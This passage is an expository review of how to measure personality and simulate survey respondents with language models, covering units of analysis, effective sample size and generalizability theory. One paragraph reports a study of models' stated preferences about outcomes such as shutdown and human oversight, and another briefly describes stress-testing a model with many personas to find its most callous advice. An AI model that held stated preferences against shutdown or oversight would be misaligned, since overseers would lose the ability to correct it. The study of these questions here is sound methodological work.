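Across the three averages, extraversion and agreeableness have a correlation of +1. Within each model the correlation is −1, because the model becomes less agreeable whenever it becomes more extraverted. A developer who saw only the averages might use a new system prompt to make model A more extraverted and expect it to become more agreeable too, but it could become less agreeable.

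The two patterns can differ because they have different causes. Differences between models come from their training and size, while differences between one model's conversations come from prompts, users and sampling. The patterns match only if both sets of causes happen to affect the traits in the same way.

The same applies to people. The Big Five come from differences between people, and they don't imply that one person's behaviour varies along the same five dimensions from week to week. This also affects how to read failed factor analyses of language models. Peereboom and colleagues compared repeated runs of a single model with answers from 365 different people. Even if the variation between runs had been meaningful, a difference in structure wouldn't have shown that the model was unlike a person. To show that, they would have needed to compare the model with one person tested many times.

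### Studying one model repeatedly

A researcher can study one model without testing a panel of others. A school could run 100 tutoring conversations with one chatbot and have teachers rate its patience in each. If the ratings average 4.1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of the average is 0.5/√100, or 0.05. The school could also count how many conversations fell below the lowest rating it would accept. Neither calculation requires variation between models. To test whether a new system prompt helps, the school could assign it to half the conversations at random and compare the results.

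The conversations have to represent the situations the school cares about. Jung and colleagues' five seeds show how much a model's answers vary when it samples again from the same prompt, but not how much they vary across users or topics. The school should therefore include conversations with pupils who are confused, bored or rude, in roughly the proportions it expects. Its conclusion would then apply to this tutor, with this system prompt and these kinds of pupils.

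### Choosing a panel by a stated rule

Researchers studying many models can state in advance which ones qualify. Meyer and colleagues tried to include nearly every model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, that had been trained to follow instructions, had public weights, and had between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. Their 46 open models are therefore close to a complete list of a defined population. Because the list is nearly complete, shared ancestry among the models doesn't bias a description of that population, but it becomes a problem when someone uses the results to predict how other or future models will behave.

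A researcher can check how far such a prediction depends on a few families by averaging the models in each family into one score or by leaving out one family at a time. Meyer and colleagues split their panel at 7.5 billion parameters and found almost the same relationship between keying and internal consistency among smaller and larger models. Size is therefore an unlikely explanation for that result, but the split doesn't test for shared ancestry, since one family can have models in both groups.

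A stated rule also determines whose behaviour the average describes. In a panel with one score per model, a 1-billion-parameter model that hardly anyone uses counts as much as GPT-5.4. Equal weighting is sensible for studying how models differ, but a researcher estimating what a typical user encounters would have to weight each model by how much people use it.

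## Treating a model as a collective

If each model counts as one respondent, even a large panel contains only a few dozen respondents, many of them related. But a single model can give thousands of different answers and play thousands of characters, so some researchers treat it as a group of respondents. This would solve the shortage of respondents if the model's answers varied as answers from a group of people do.

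### Answers, personas and authors

"Collective" can refer to the spread of a model's answers to one prompt, to the personas it can adopt, or to the people who wrote its training text.

The model that had a 60% chance of answering the party item with a 4 could be one slightly unsure respondent, or a collective in which 60% of the members would answer 4. The best argument for the second reading is that pre-training rewards a model for matching how often each continuation occurs. If 60% of the people who answered this item in the training text chose 4, then 60% is the most accurate prediction, and the model's probabilities work like a poll. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answer probabilities on opinion questions with the answers of American demographic groups. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls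 this the de facto standard way to survey a language model.

A model can answer a whole questionnaire as a single persona, and a researcher can choose which personas to include and compare them with real people who fit the same descriptions. *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours* (Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow, 2024) describes an influential early example by Argyle and colleagues, who gave GPT-3 basic facts about people, such as age, sex, ethnicity and religious attendance. GPT-3 reproduced the voting preferences of real people with the same characteristics.

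The people who wrote a model's training text may explain why it answers as it does, but a researcher can't count them as respondents. The argument for counting them is that almost everything the model has learned about how people answer questions comes from their writing. But nobody selected them to represent a population. Someone who posts online every day contributes far more than someone who never does, and post-training changes the balance again. According to the literature review in *Plausible but Not Valid*, Santurkar and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 mostly reflected the views of liberal, college-educated Americans, and a later study of international surveys found a tilt towards Western, English-speaking, urban populations. A researcher also can't tell which writers influenced an answer or ask one of them a second question.

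The sample size depends heavily on which of these readings a researcher chooses. Giving 50 personas the party item 20 times each produces 1,000 answers from 50 characters, shaped by an unknown number of authors.

### Answer probabilities and the order of the options

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested whether a model's answer probabilities behave like a poll. They took 25 questions from the 2019 American Community Survey, an annual US Census Bureau survey, and gave them to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the option labels ("A", "B" and so on) with the answers of about 3.2 million people.

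Americans split almost evenly on the question about their sex, while most answer "No" when asked if they have given birth in the past year. The base models' answers were about as spread out on one question as on the other. How evenly a model divided its answers depended much more on the model than on the question.

The labels were part of the reason. Every model had a substantial bias related to the label "A", and the smaller ones tended to choose it almost regardless of the question. The researchers corrected for this by averaging each model's answers over many different orders of the options, which removes the bias but can produce misleading results. Suppose a model always chooses "A". Its answers describe an all-male population when "male" comes first and an all-female one when "female" does. The average is half men and half women, which is close to the truth even though the model's answer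 never depended on the question. The same method would imply that half of the people asked about childbirth gave birth in the past year, which is far too high.

The base models came close to this pattern, giving nearly uniform answers after the correction. Post-trained models varied more from question to question, but their answers were still more evenly spread than those of any human population in the comparison. Post-training tended to bring the answers closer to the census only in models with more than 70 billion parameters.

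This also gives a simple explanation for claims that a model represents one demographic group better than another. If a model's answers are close to uniform, it will look most like whichever group is most evenly divided on the questions asked. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the census survey and in opinion surveys from earlier research. The models they tested are now old, so the newest ones may do better. Anyone who uses answer probabilities as a poll should still reverse the order of the options first, since that takes very little work.

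A model can give the right probabilities for every question without producing realistic respondents. Suppose half a town answers 5 to both "Start conversations" and "Feel comfortable around people", and the other half answers 1 to both. The model would correctly give each answer half the time. But if a researcher samples the two items separately and pairs the results, a quarter of the simulated people start conversations despite feeling very uncomfortable around others, and another quarter feel very comfortable around others but don't start conversations. The correlation between the items is 1 in the town and 0 in the simulation.

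*Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) found a milder version of this problem in decision models, a type of language model, available since autumn 2026, that returns a probability for every point on a rating scale instead of writing text. The study gave 14 of these models profiles of real employees and a workplace survey. Sampling each answer from the probabilities brought the answer frequencies closer to the human ones than rounding each item's average to a single answer did. But sampling also made the correlations between items less like the human ones in all 14 models, and for half of the models the similarity score fell by more than half.

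### Personas as respondents

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) provides the main evidence that personas can produce usable test scores. It is the research behind the "scientifically validated" framework that Cambridge later announced. The researchers tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. Each prompt included one of 50 short self-descriptions, such as one of an animal shelter worker whose favourite food is mushroom ravioli. They combined these with different instructions and answer formats to create 1,250 simulated respondents per model.

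Each simulated respondent took two Big Five questionnaires, one with 300 items and one with 44, and 11 tests of related characteristics. The researchers gave each item separately and took the answer option with the highest probability. For them to conclude that a model had validly expressed a trait, its scores had to pass every check:

- The items on each scale had to be internally consistent.
- Scores for a trait on the long questionnaire had to agree with scores for the same trait on the short one. On average, this correlation had to be at least 0.40 higher than the correlations with other traits.
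- The scores had to be related to the other 11 tests at least as strongly as human scores are.

Some models met these standards under specific prompts, and the evidence was stronger for larger and instruction-tuned models. The researchers could also raise or lower a trait in nine steps by adding adjectives to the prompt, and the changes also appeared in social media posts the models wrote.

These checks are much more demanding than a high Cronbach's alpha. A general habit of choosing high numbers could also raise the correlations between different traits, which would make the scores fail the second check. But the results concern differences between one model's characters. A questionnaire that separates the shelter worker from an aquarium blogger may still not separate one model from another.

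The effective sample size is also smaller than 1,250, because the simulated respondents share 50 descriptions. If the scores of respondents with the same description correlate at, say, 0.6, the sample is equivalent to 1,250/(1 + 24 × 0.6), or about 81, independent respondents.

Petrov and colleagues, including Serapio-García, then tested whether the method works for personas based on real people. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 two sets of personas. One had 150 generic descriptions like those in the earlier research. The other had 1,000 profiles from a large BBC personality survey in the UK. These profiles mostly listed facts such as age, education, occupation, income and number of children.

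With generic descriptions, alpha was at least .70 on 11 of 13 scales for GPT-3.5 and on all 13 for GPT-4. With the profiles of real people, it reached .70 on only three scales for GPT-3.5 and four for GPT-4, and six of GPT-3.5's values were between .10 and .50. The answers also clustered on the socially desirable side of the scale. But the generic personas' Big Five traits correlated with each other much more strongly than people's do.

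The low alphas may result from how Petrov and colleagues sent the items rather than from the models misunderstanding the profiles. Each item went in a separate request at temperature zero. Two married teachers of 45 may differ greatly in extraversion, but if their profiles are identical, the model will answer the same way for both. A higher temperature would only add unrelated noise to each answer. A real teacher's extraversion affects all of her answers to extraversion items. With separate requests, only the profile can link the model's answers in this way, and demographic facts are weak predictors of personality.

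If a model answers all the items in one reply, each answer can take the earlier ones into account, so a simulated person can be consistent in ways the profile doesn't specify. More recent research has mostly used this approach.

### The 2026 audits

*Plausible but Not Valid*, from August 2026, compared 37 models with 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 items about their performance, engagement at work and attitudes to change. In the main test, each model received the profiles of 100 of these employees and answered all 68 items as each person. Each profile listed 11 facts, including age, position, sector and how much the organisation had recently changed.

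The researchers compared answer frequencies, correlations between items, internal consistency, group differences, and an indirect effect in which attitudes toward change influence performance through engagement. They combined these comparisons with the full human sample into one score, where 1 means perfect similarity. The real answers of the same 100 employees scored 0.886, and the best language model, MiniMax M3, scored 0.814.

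A Gaussian copula, a statistical program with no language model in it, did about as well, at 0.824. It generates random answers with the same frequencies and correlations as the real answers of the other 163 employees. A researcher who has that many human answers could therefore simulate more about as well without a language model. A researcher who has none can't use the copula or check whether a language model's answers are any good.

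A simple classifier separated the simulated employees from real ones almost perfectly for every model. The simulated employees also used less of the scale, with a typical standard deviation of 0.79 across one respondent's answers, compared with 1.19 for real employees.

In October, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė repeated the comparison with 47 text-generating models, including 11 newer ones such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. For the typical model, the average correlation between items was 0.36, compared with 0.25 for the same 100 people, and the median alpha was 0.88, compared with 0.81. These models were therefore too consistent within a single reply, whereas Petrov and colleagues found too little consistency with separate requests. A researcher who looked only at alpha would conclude that the simulated employees were better respondents than the real ones.

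The newer models did not improve on the older ones. Their median score was 0.641, compared with 0.701, although this difference could be due to chance. In five of ten product lines, the latest model scored lower than an earlier one by more than the sampling noise, and it did not score higher by that much in any of them.

With samples of only 100 people, the similarity score can't show whether the best models are more or less realistic than real people. When the researchers used only the 100 profiled employees as the standard, other samples of 100 real employees averaged 0.79, and eight language models scored higher. The evidence on variety is clearer because it doesn't depend on the combined score.

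### Missing variety

In earlier work that both audits cite, Wang and colleagues argued that language models flatten identity groups. When a prompt's only detail about the respondent is that she is a woman, for example, the model tends to answer as one of a few generic characters.

The October audit includes a direct measure of this narrowness. For 30 of the employees, researchers had sent the same profile to each of 31 models 20 times. They compared the spread of the repeated answers with the spread of answers among real employees. For a typical model, the repeated answers were about as varied as an even choice between 1.4 options, while the real employees' answers were as varied as an even choice between 3.9. (These figures convert the reported entropies of 0.32 and 1.36 nats.)

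This comparison would be unfair if people with the same profile usually gave the same answers, since the real employees had many different profiles. But a statistical model that used the profiles to predict a person's answers did only 1.0% better than one that ignored them and used the other employees' answer frequencies. With only 163 people to learn from, the profile-based model may have missed some real patterns. Still, people with the same profile probably differ almost as much as people in general, and the language models' repeated answers leave out most of those differences.

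The August audit tested whether combining models could restore variety, since different companies' models have different habits. It averaged the whole panel's answers for each simulated employee. The result scored 0.560, lower than every individual model.

For example, suppose one model gives Ona a 5 and Jonas a 3 on some item, while another gives Ona a 3 and Jonas a 5. Each model has simulated two people who differ, but averaging the models gives both people a 4. Averaging keeps the differences the models agree on, which mostly come from facts in the profile, and cancels the rest. But real people differ mostly for reasons the profile doesn't mention. The averaged answers also scored zero on the indirect effect from attitudes through engagement to performance.

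A researcher could instead take each simulated person from a randomly chosen model, which would preserve more of the variation. But some of that variation would come from differences between the models' response biases, and there is no reason to expect these to resemble the differences between Lithuanian employees.

### How many people a model is worth

Repeatedly querying one model has a similar limit. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, compare a language model to the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside. Their imaginary machine contains κ people, drawn at random from the survey's target population. For each question, the machine picks one of these people at random and returns that person's answer. With enough queries, a researcher will learn the average answer of the κ people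 exactly, but further queries add no information about anyone outside the machine.

The formula for a panel of related models also shows how much these answers are worth. Suppose that each hidden person always answers a question in the same way, and that answers in the whole population have variance σ². Any two of the machine's answers come from the same person with probability 1/κ, in which case they are identical. Otherwise they come from two unrelated people. The correlation between two answers is therefore

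ρ = 1/κ

and the variance of the average of n answers is

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This variance describes how much the average would change if a different random set of people were inside the machine. The average of m independent people's answers has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of independent people who would provide an equally precise average:

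m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the machine contains ten people, ρ is 0.1, and the effective sample size grows as follows.

| Answers from the machine | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 |

Ten answers give only about as much information as one answer each from five different people, because the machine will probably pick some people more than once and others not at all. However many answers the researcher collects, they never give more information than ten people would.

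The limit rises if the hidden people are inconsistent. If one person's answers to the same question correlate at only 0.5, ρ falls to 0.05, and a thousand answers are worth about 19.6 single answers from different people. Asking ten inconsistent people many times gives a better estimate of their average view than asking each once, but it gives no information about an eleventh person.

Huang and colleagues estimate κ from questions that real people have also answered, because nobody can count it directly inside a model. Suppose 40% of people say yes to a question and a model says yes 60% of the time. With 23 answers from the model, a typical 95% confidence interval just reaches the true figure of 40%. With 1,000 answers, the interval narrows to about 57% to 63% and excludes the true figure. The researchers look for the largest number of answers at which such intervals still contain the human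 average for most questions. They widen the intervals and then adjust the estimate of κ to compensate.

They applied the method to eight models, the newest being GPT-5 mini. On 385 questions from American opinion surveys, GPT-4o had the highest estimate, at about 58 people. On school mathematics questions, the estimates for all eight models were around 20 or lower. A company that replaced a survey of 1,000 Americans with 1,000 answers from GPT-4o would therefore have the equivalent of a very small survey, but an ordinary margin-of-error calculation would not show this.

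The figure of 58 assumes that the hidden people are a random sample of the population, but a model's mistakes may come from a consistent bias, such as one towards the opinions of liberal graduates. The method can't distinguish a small fair sample from a large biased one, because it gives a low number for both. So κ is best understood as a measure of how closely a model's answers match those of a particular population, rather than as a literal count of people. Each estimate applies only to one model, prompted in one way, and to questions similar to those used to produce it.

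A researcher can still use repeated answers to describe the model itself. If the claim is that GPT-4o says yes to a certain prompt 60% of the time, the hidden people are part of what the researcher is measuring, and it doesn't matter whether they represent anyone else. Answers from fresh contexts are independent, so 1,000 of them count as 1,000 observations, and the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points. The discount to the sample size applies only when a researcher uses the answers to make a claim about people.

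### What a simulated population can support

A simulated population may still be useful for planning a study of real people, particularly if the researcher needs only the direction of a difference. *Plausible but Not Valid* tested this by changing only one fact in each profile. Changing whether someone was a manager moved the answers by an average of 0.49 human standard deviations, close to the 0.46 difference between real managers and other employees, and nearly always in the same direction. Changing the person's gender moved the answers by only 0.06, and the real men and women did not differ significantly.

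This is encouraging, but the link between management positions and engagement is well known, so the models may have learned it from the research literature. Predicting a known difference is weak evidence that a model can predict one that nobody has written about.

Simulated respondents can also suggest effects that don't exist. The same audit tested seven indirect effects that were absent in the human data, and four of them were statistically significant in the simulated employees' answers. The researchers pooled the answers of all the models for this test. In such a large sample, even a small tendency that the models share can become statistically significant, because the standard calculation treats every simulated person as an independent source of evidence. Anyone who uses a model for a pilot study therefore needs to confirm the results with real participants.

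Predictions about individuals are worse. In the October audit, all 14 decision models predicted each employee's answers less accurately than the answer frequencies of other employees did. The August audit used simulated answers to build a formula that predicts performance from attitudes and engagement. On real employees, this formula did worse than predicting the average for everyone. A formula built from human answers explained 28% of the variation in performance.

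A range of personas is more informative about the model that plays them than about people. Suppose a developer wants to know how callous a model's advice can become when users assign it different characters. The developer could try a thousand personas and look for the worst advice, even if only one persona produced it. The personas wouldn't have to resemble any human population, and the average would matter much less than the extremes. The result would show what users can make the model do, but it wouldn't describe how the default assistant behaves.

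## Choosing the unit to fit the claim

Whether a researcher should count models, personas or conversations as respondents depends on the claim. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) accept that a model could be an individual in one evaluation and a population in another, but they object when researchers choose a unit without defining or justifying it.

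### Why the unit needs a justification

Test designers calibrate items on a sample from a population, so they can't build a test for language models until they decide what counts as one member of that population, such as a model or a persona. They need a representative sample of whichever unit they choose, and an item that works well for personas may fail for models.

Sühr and colleagues use the Big Five item "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" to illustrate the problem. Among 470 people, openness accounted for about 36% of the variation in answers to this item (a loading of .60). The researchers gave GPT-4 the questionnaire 100 times at a temperature of 1 and treated each run as a respondent. They had to drop 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time. For the item about inventiveness, openness accounted for only about 6% of the variation (a loading of .25),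 and they conclude that this item can't measure the personality of language models.

That conclusion is broader than the experiment supports, because repeated runs of one model differ mostly by chance. The result is a good reason not to use the test on a population of GPT-4 runs, but it doesn't show whether the item could distinguish GPT-4 from Claude. Sühr and colleagues call the population view disputable, but used it to avoid defining a representative sample of models.

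### Splitting the variation by source

Generalizability theory lets researchers make the choice of unit explicit. Lee Cronbach, the psychologist behind Cronbach's alpha, introduced it with two colleagues in 1963, and *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (Cronbach et al., 1972) set it out in full. Classical test theory puts everything except the true score into a single error term, which generalizability theory divides among its sources, such as the choice of question or the person marking the answer.

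Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, explains the method with an invented writing exam. People's average scores have a variance of .25. Some people do better on one essay question than on another, which adds .15, and some do better with one rater than with another, which adds .04. The remainder is .12. If everyone answers three questions and two raters mark each essay, the examiner divides each source of error by the number of conditions it is averaged over:

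.15/3 + .04/2 + .12/6 = .09

The reliability is .25/(.25 + .09), or .74.

Another examiner plans to use the same three questions every time. For this examiner, being good at those particular questions is part of what the exam measures, so the .05 from the questions counts as signal instead of error. The reliability rises to .30/(.30 + .04), or .88, although the essays and marks are the same. But the examiner can't conclude anything about how people would do on other questions.

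Generalizability theory replaces the true score with a "universe score", the average over all the conditions that the person using the test would accept (Shavelson and Webb, 1981, *Generalizability Theory*). This helps with language models because a model's true score changes with the temperature. The researcher has to state which temperatures, wordings and system prompts count, and the universe score is the average over those.

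Jean Cardinet and colleagues proposed a principle of symmetry, which says that any source of variation can be the thing a researcher measures. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven language models scored the same texts. Some models gave higher scores overall, which accounted for 33.4% of the variation, and models disagreed about particular texts, which accounted for much of another 32.2%. The study was about the texts, so both kinds of variation were unwanted. A researcher studying how generously different models mark would want to measure the 33.4%.

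### A worked example

Suppose a researcher measures agreeableness in many models, using several personas for each model and several wordings of the test. The scores have these invented variances:

| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between models | 0.10 |
| Differences between personas within a model | 0.20 |
| Models reacting differently to the same wording | 0.15 |
| Everything else | 0.05 |

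To compare models, the researcher wants the 0.10, and everything else in the table is error. With p personas per model and w wordings,

reliability = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.20/p + 0.15/w + 0.05/(p × w))

With one persona and one wording, this is 0.10/0.50, or 0.20. With 20 personas and 10 wordings, it is about 0.80.

For comparing personas within one model, the relevant variance is the 0.20 between personas. Differences between models no longer matter, and neither does a model's reaction to a wording, because it shifts all of that model's personas by the same amount. Over ten wordings, the reliability is 0.20/(0.20 + 0.05/10), or about 0.98.

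| Personas per model | Wordings | Reliability for comparing models | Reliability for comparing personas within a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | No comparison possible |
| 1 | 10 | 0.31 | No comparison possible |
| 20 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

In the third row, the same answers are reliable enough to compare personas but much too unreliable to compare models. Adding only wordings or only personas would not fix this, because each reduces only part of the error.

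The researcher could also save effort by giving every model the same persona prompts. If a "kind nurse" prompt makes every model more agreeable by the same amount, it doesn't affect the comparison between models. Only the part of the 0.20 that differs from model to model would still be error.

In real data, the sizes of these variances depend heavily on what researchers choose to sample. In *Stable Personas* (2026), the assigned persona accounted for 92.3% of the variation in self-reports and the choice of model for only 0.3%. The personas were designed to differ in how strongly they expressed a characteristic, and more extreme personas would make the persona's share larger still. The models still differed in observers' ratings of the moderate personas, where Claude's averaged 10.0, compared with 18.0 for DeepSeek's and 18.6 for GPT-5.1's.

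*Measure what Matters* (2025) used situational judgment tests and found that personas accounted for only 3.75% of the variation, compared with 38.9% for the scenarios. If every persona answers the same scenarios, differences in the scenarios' average scores don't affect the comparison between personas, but the remaining 57% of the variation can. If all of that remainder is error, a researcher would need about 61 scenarios to compare personas with a reliability of 0.80. The true number may be lower, because some of the remainder probably reflects personas reacting differently to particular scenarios.

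A researcher also can't safely apply these figures from one model to another. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) measured features of models' language as they played personas. On average, the persona explained about half of the variation between samples for Qwen3-4B but 17% for MiniMax-M2-Her. To describe a persona's style with a reliability of 0.80, a researcher would need about four samples from Qwen3-4B and about 20 from MiniMax-M2-Her.

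### "This product behaves agreeably"

The unit for this claim is a conversation with one product, and the researcher has to sample the situations the product will meet, as in the example of the school's tutor. According to *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (2026), a study of people normally supports a claim about people outside the study, but a study of one fixed model does not sample a population of systems. Its results therefore extend only to new material of the kind the researcher sampled.

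Calling a product agreeable also means comparing it with a standard, which is harder than ranking. If rude users lower every chatbot's rating by half a point, the ranking stays the same, but a product that met the standard with polite users may fall below it with rude ones. The average difficulty of the situations therefore counts as error. In Brennan's exam, adding the equivalent sources of error lowers the coefficient from .74 to .68.

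Neutral tests can make a product look more stable than it is. In *PTCBENCH* (2026), the reliability of a single personality assessment fell from .96 to .86 for Gemini and from .87 to .79 for Claude when the prompts described a situation. A report on a product should therefore list the situations tested, along with the version, date, system prompt and number of conversations. It should give the spread of the ratings as well as their average, because a good average does not help a user whose conversation falls well below it.

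### "Model A is more agreeable than model B"

When the claim is that model A differs from model B, the unit is the model. If the claim is only about those two, the researcher doesn't need a representative sample of models, but needs to test both on the same wordings and situations, and on enough of them to show that the difference doesn't depend on which ones were chosen.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest difference between two systems that a test can detect with 95% confidence:

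smallest detectable difference ≈ 1.96 × √(2 × error variance)

In the worked example, 20 personas and 10 wordings leave an error variance of about 0.025, so the two averages have to differ by about 0.44 points. If the models' universe scores follow a bell curve, only about a third of randomly chosen pairs differ by that much. A reliability of 0.80 may therefore be enough to sort models roughly but too low to separate a particular pair. With one persona and one wording, the models would have to differ by about 1.75 points, nearly half the range of a five-point scale.

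A narrower claim needs less data. If the researcher cares only about each model's default assistant, the difference between two assistants is part of the signal, just like the fixed essay questions. If default assistants differ as much as other personas, ten wordings give a reliability of 0.30/(0.30 + 0.02), or about 0.94. They probably differ less, because companies train them towards similar ideals. The claim also wouldn't cover how a model behaves when a user assigns it another character.

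The researcher should test each combination more than once, since a single run can't separate random variation from a real effect of the wording. The report should give the difference between A and B with its uncertainty and state whether any wording reversed their order.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) shows how uncertain such comparisons can be. It analysed safety scores for five models on four benchmarks with four scaffolds (the software that surrounds a model and organises its work). The reliability for comparing the models was 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.88, so the ranking could be worthless or quite dependable. Tripling the benchmarks and doubling the scaffolds would raise the estimate only to about 0.51.

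### "The model can stand in for voters"

This claim is about people, so the unit is a simulated voter, and the researcher needs profiles that represent the electorate and real answers from the same kinds of people. If the claim is only that the model can predict the average answer to each question, the unit is the question, and the researcher has to sample many questions whose results the model hasn't seen.

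High reliability does not show that simulated voters vary as much as real ones. Suppose the variance between simulated voters is 10% of the variance between real voters, and repeated answers from the same simulated voter add another 1%. The reliability is 10/11, or .91, but the simulation still lacks nearly nine-tenths of the human variation. *Answering the persona, not the person* avoids this problem by reporting both the variance between simulated voters and the variance across repeated answers as shares of the human variance, which is a good format for such reports.

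A claim that a model predicts individuals is stronger than a claim that it predicts averages. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) subtracted the average answer to each question from people's answers. Repeated testing showed that 61% of the remaining variation was stable. People's own earlier answers recovered 58% of this stable part, while a language model recovered only about 10%, even though it had detailed information about each person's background, personality and economic preferences. A campaign could perhaps use such a model to guess which policies are popular, but would learn little about which voters favour them.

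The report should compare the simulation with a simple statistical program, as *Plausible but Not Valid* did, and give the effective sample size instead of the number of generated answers. Researchers disagree about whether it should also include a test of measurement invariance. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) calls such tests irrelevant to simulated personas, partly because many human groups fail them too. This is a good reason not to treat one failed test as proof that a simulation is useless. But a model meant to imitate people also has to imitate the relationships between their answers, and a researcher who plans to analyse those relationships needs to check them.

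### "The model has a personality"

When someone claims that a model has a personality, the right unit depends on what they mean by "model". If the personality belongs to the assistant, the researcher has to follow the assistant across conversations and tasks. If it belongs to the weights, it should also be recognisable when the model plays other characters. In either case, the researcher needs several models for comparison, because psychologists define personality by how individuals differ.

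Ye and colleagues define a trait in a language model as a systematic pattern in its responses, and make no claim about an underlying psychological state. Sühr and colleagues adopt a stricter definition of validity from Borsboom and others, in which the trait has to exist and differences in it have to cause differences in the scores.

Even the modest version requires the pattern to hold when the test changes. Hung (2026) examined this for stated preferences in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, a paper from a short research sprint. Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes, including shutdown, repetitive work and human oversight, in five question formats, and ran every combination five times. One format, for example, asked for a choice between two outcomes, and another asked for an exchange rate between them. Three models, including Claude, left too many gaps for the main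 analysis.

Among the other five, 87.6% of the variation that distinguished one model's preferences from another's depended on the format. In simulated data without any format effect, the same calculation gave an average of 28%. The variance of the stable differences between models' preferences was 0.028, compared with 0.196 for the differences that changed with the format and 0.328 for those between repeated runs. For one format and one run, the reliability is therefore

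0.028 / (0.028 + 0.196 + 0.328) ≈ 0.05

With all five formats and five runs of each, reliability was 0.35. Doubling the number of runs would raise it only to 0.38, while doubling the number of formats would raise it to 0.52. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats. Views on human oversight were an exception, with a reliability of 0.89 when analysed alone. One stable preference is some evidence of a disposition, but a claim about a whole personality would need many stable preferences.

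Researchers should also put the claim to a test it could easily fail. Sühr and colleagues warn that "human-like" average scores are a weak test, because human averages are often near the middle of the scale, and a model that gives every item the same number can also score there. For a stronger test, researchers would predict in advance how a model will behave in an unfamiliar task and how it will differ from other models. They should report the failed predictions too.

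### What splitting the variation can't settle

Averaging over wordings makes sense only if they all measure the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes this a formal assumption and requires different wordings to keep the same task, answer format and scoring. Hung's formats vary much more. Choosing between outcomes and predicting that choice gave almost identical average rankings of the outcomes (a correlation of .99). But the rankings from choosing had a correlation of −.29 with those from a format that described increasing costs in words, though Hung couldn't fully rule out a scoring error in that format. If the formats measure different things, averaging 38 of them would produce a stable number with no clear meaning.

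The estimates are also unstable when a study samples only a few conditions. Shavelson and Webb report simulations in which stable estimates of the variance between test conditions required at least eight conditions of each kind. Hung used only five models and five formats, so the finding that format matters is better supported than the figure of 38.

A more basic objection is that high reliability doesn't show that any unit has the trait. The 0.10 for models in the worked example could come entirely from response bias, and a generalizability analysis would still correctly show that the models differ reliably. Finding out what they differ in requires balanced items and evidence from behaviour.

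The rapid turnover of models makes any claim about models in general harder to support. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) questions whether a population of language models exists in the usual statistical sense, because developers release only models that do well in internal tests and the set of models changes quickly. Sühr and colleagues add that a public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them built from very few pre-trained ones. Norms based on this year's models might be out of date by next year. This problem affects claims about one named product or two named models much less, because they don't depend on what other models exist.

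### Tests built for AI and benchmarks as rankings

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop adapting human tests and start from how language models differ. Some human traits, such as anxiety, may be meaningless for models, and some useful traits for models may have no human counterpart. Designers would then choose a unit, sample it, calibrate the items and check that the scores predict behaviour.

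Researchers also have an advantage over psychologists, because they can change a model's training data or its context and see whether the scores move as the theory predicts. If they did, that would be direct evidence that the supposed trait affects the scores. The work would still be slow. Sühr and colleagues point out that psychologists needed decades of experiments to establish that working memory is distinct from short-term memory. Contreras's questionnaire for chatbots also shows that a test can cover suitable topics and get consistent answers without predicting behaviour.

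The main defence of current practice is that a test can be useful without measuring a trait. Sühr and colleagues discuss this view using Moritz Hardt's argument that benchmarks have driven progress in machine learning by giving researchers a shared way to rank models. When other researchers rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking mostly stayed the same. A developer choosing between two training methods may only need to know which one ranks higher.

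Sühr and colleagues accept this defence for rankings, but cite evidence that the order is stable only among models trained on the same data. A ranking also depends on what the benchmark contains. MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so a simple average favours models that are good at law. This weighting is acceptable in a competition with published rules, but it gives no reason to call the winner more intelligent.

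A personality questionnaire could be useful in the same way if its ranking of models also held outside the questionnaire. The evidence so far is discouraging. Contreras wrote direct statements and short scenarios, and the two produced unrelated rankings of the same models.
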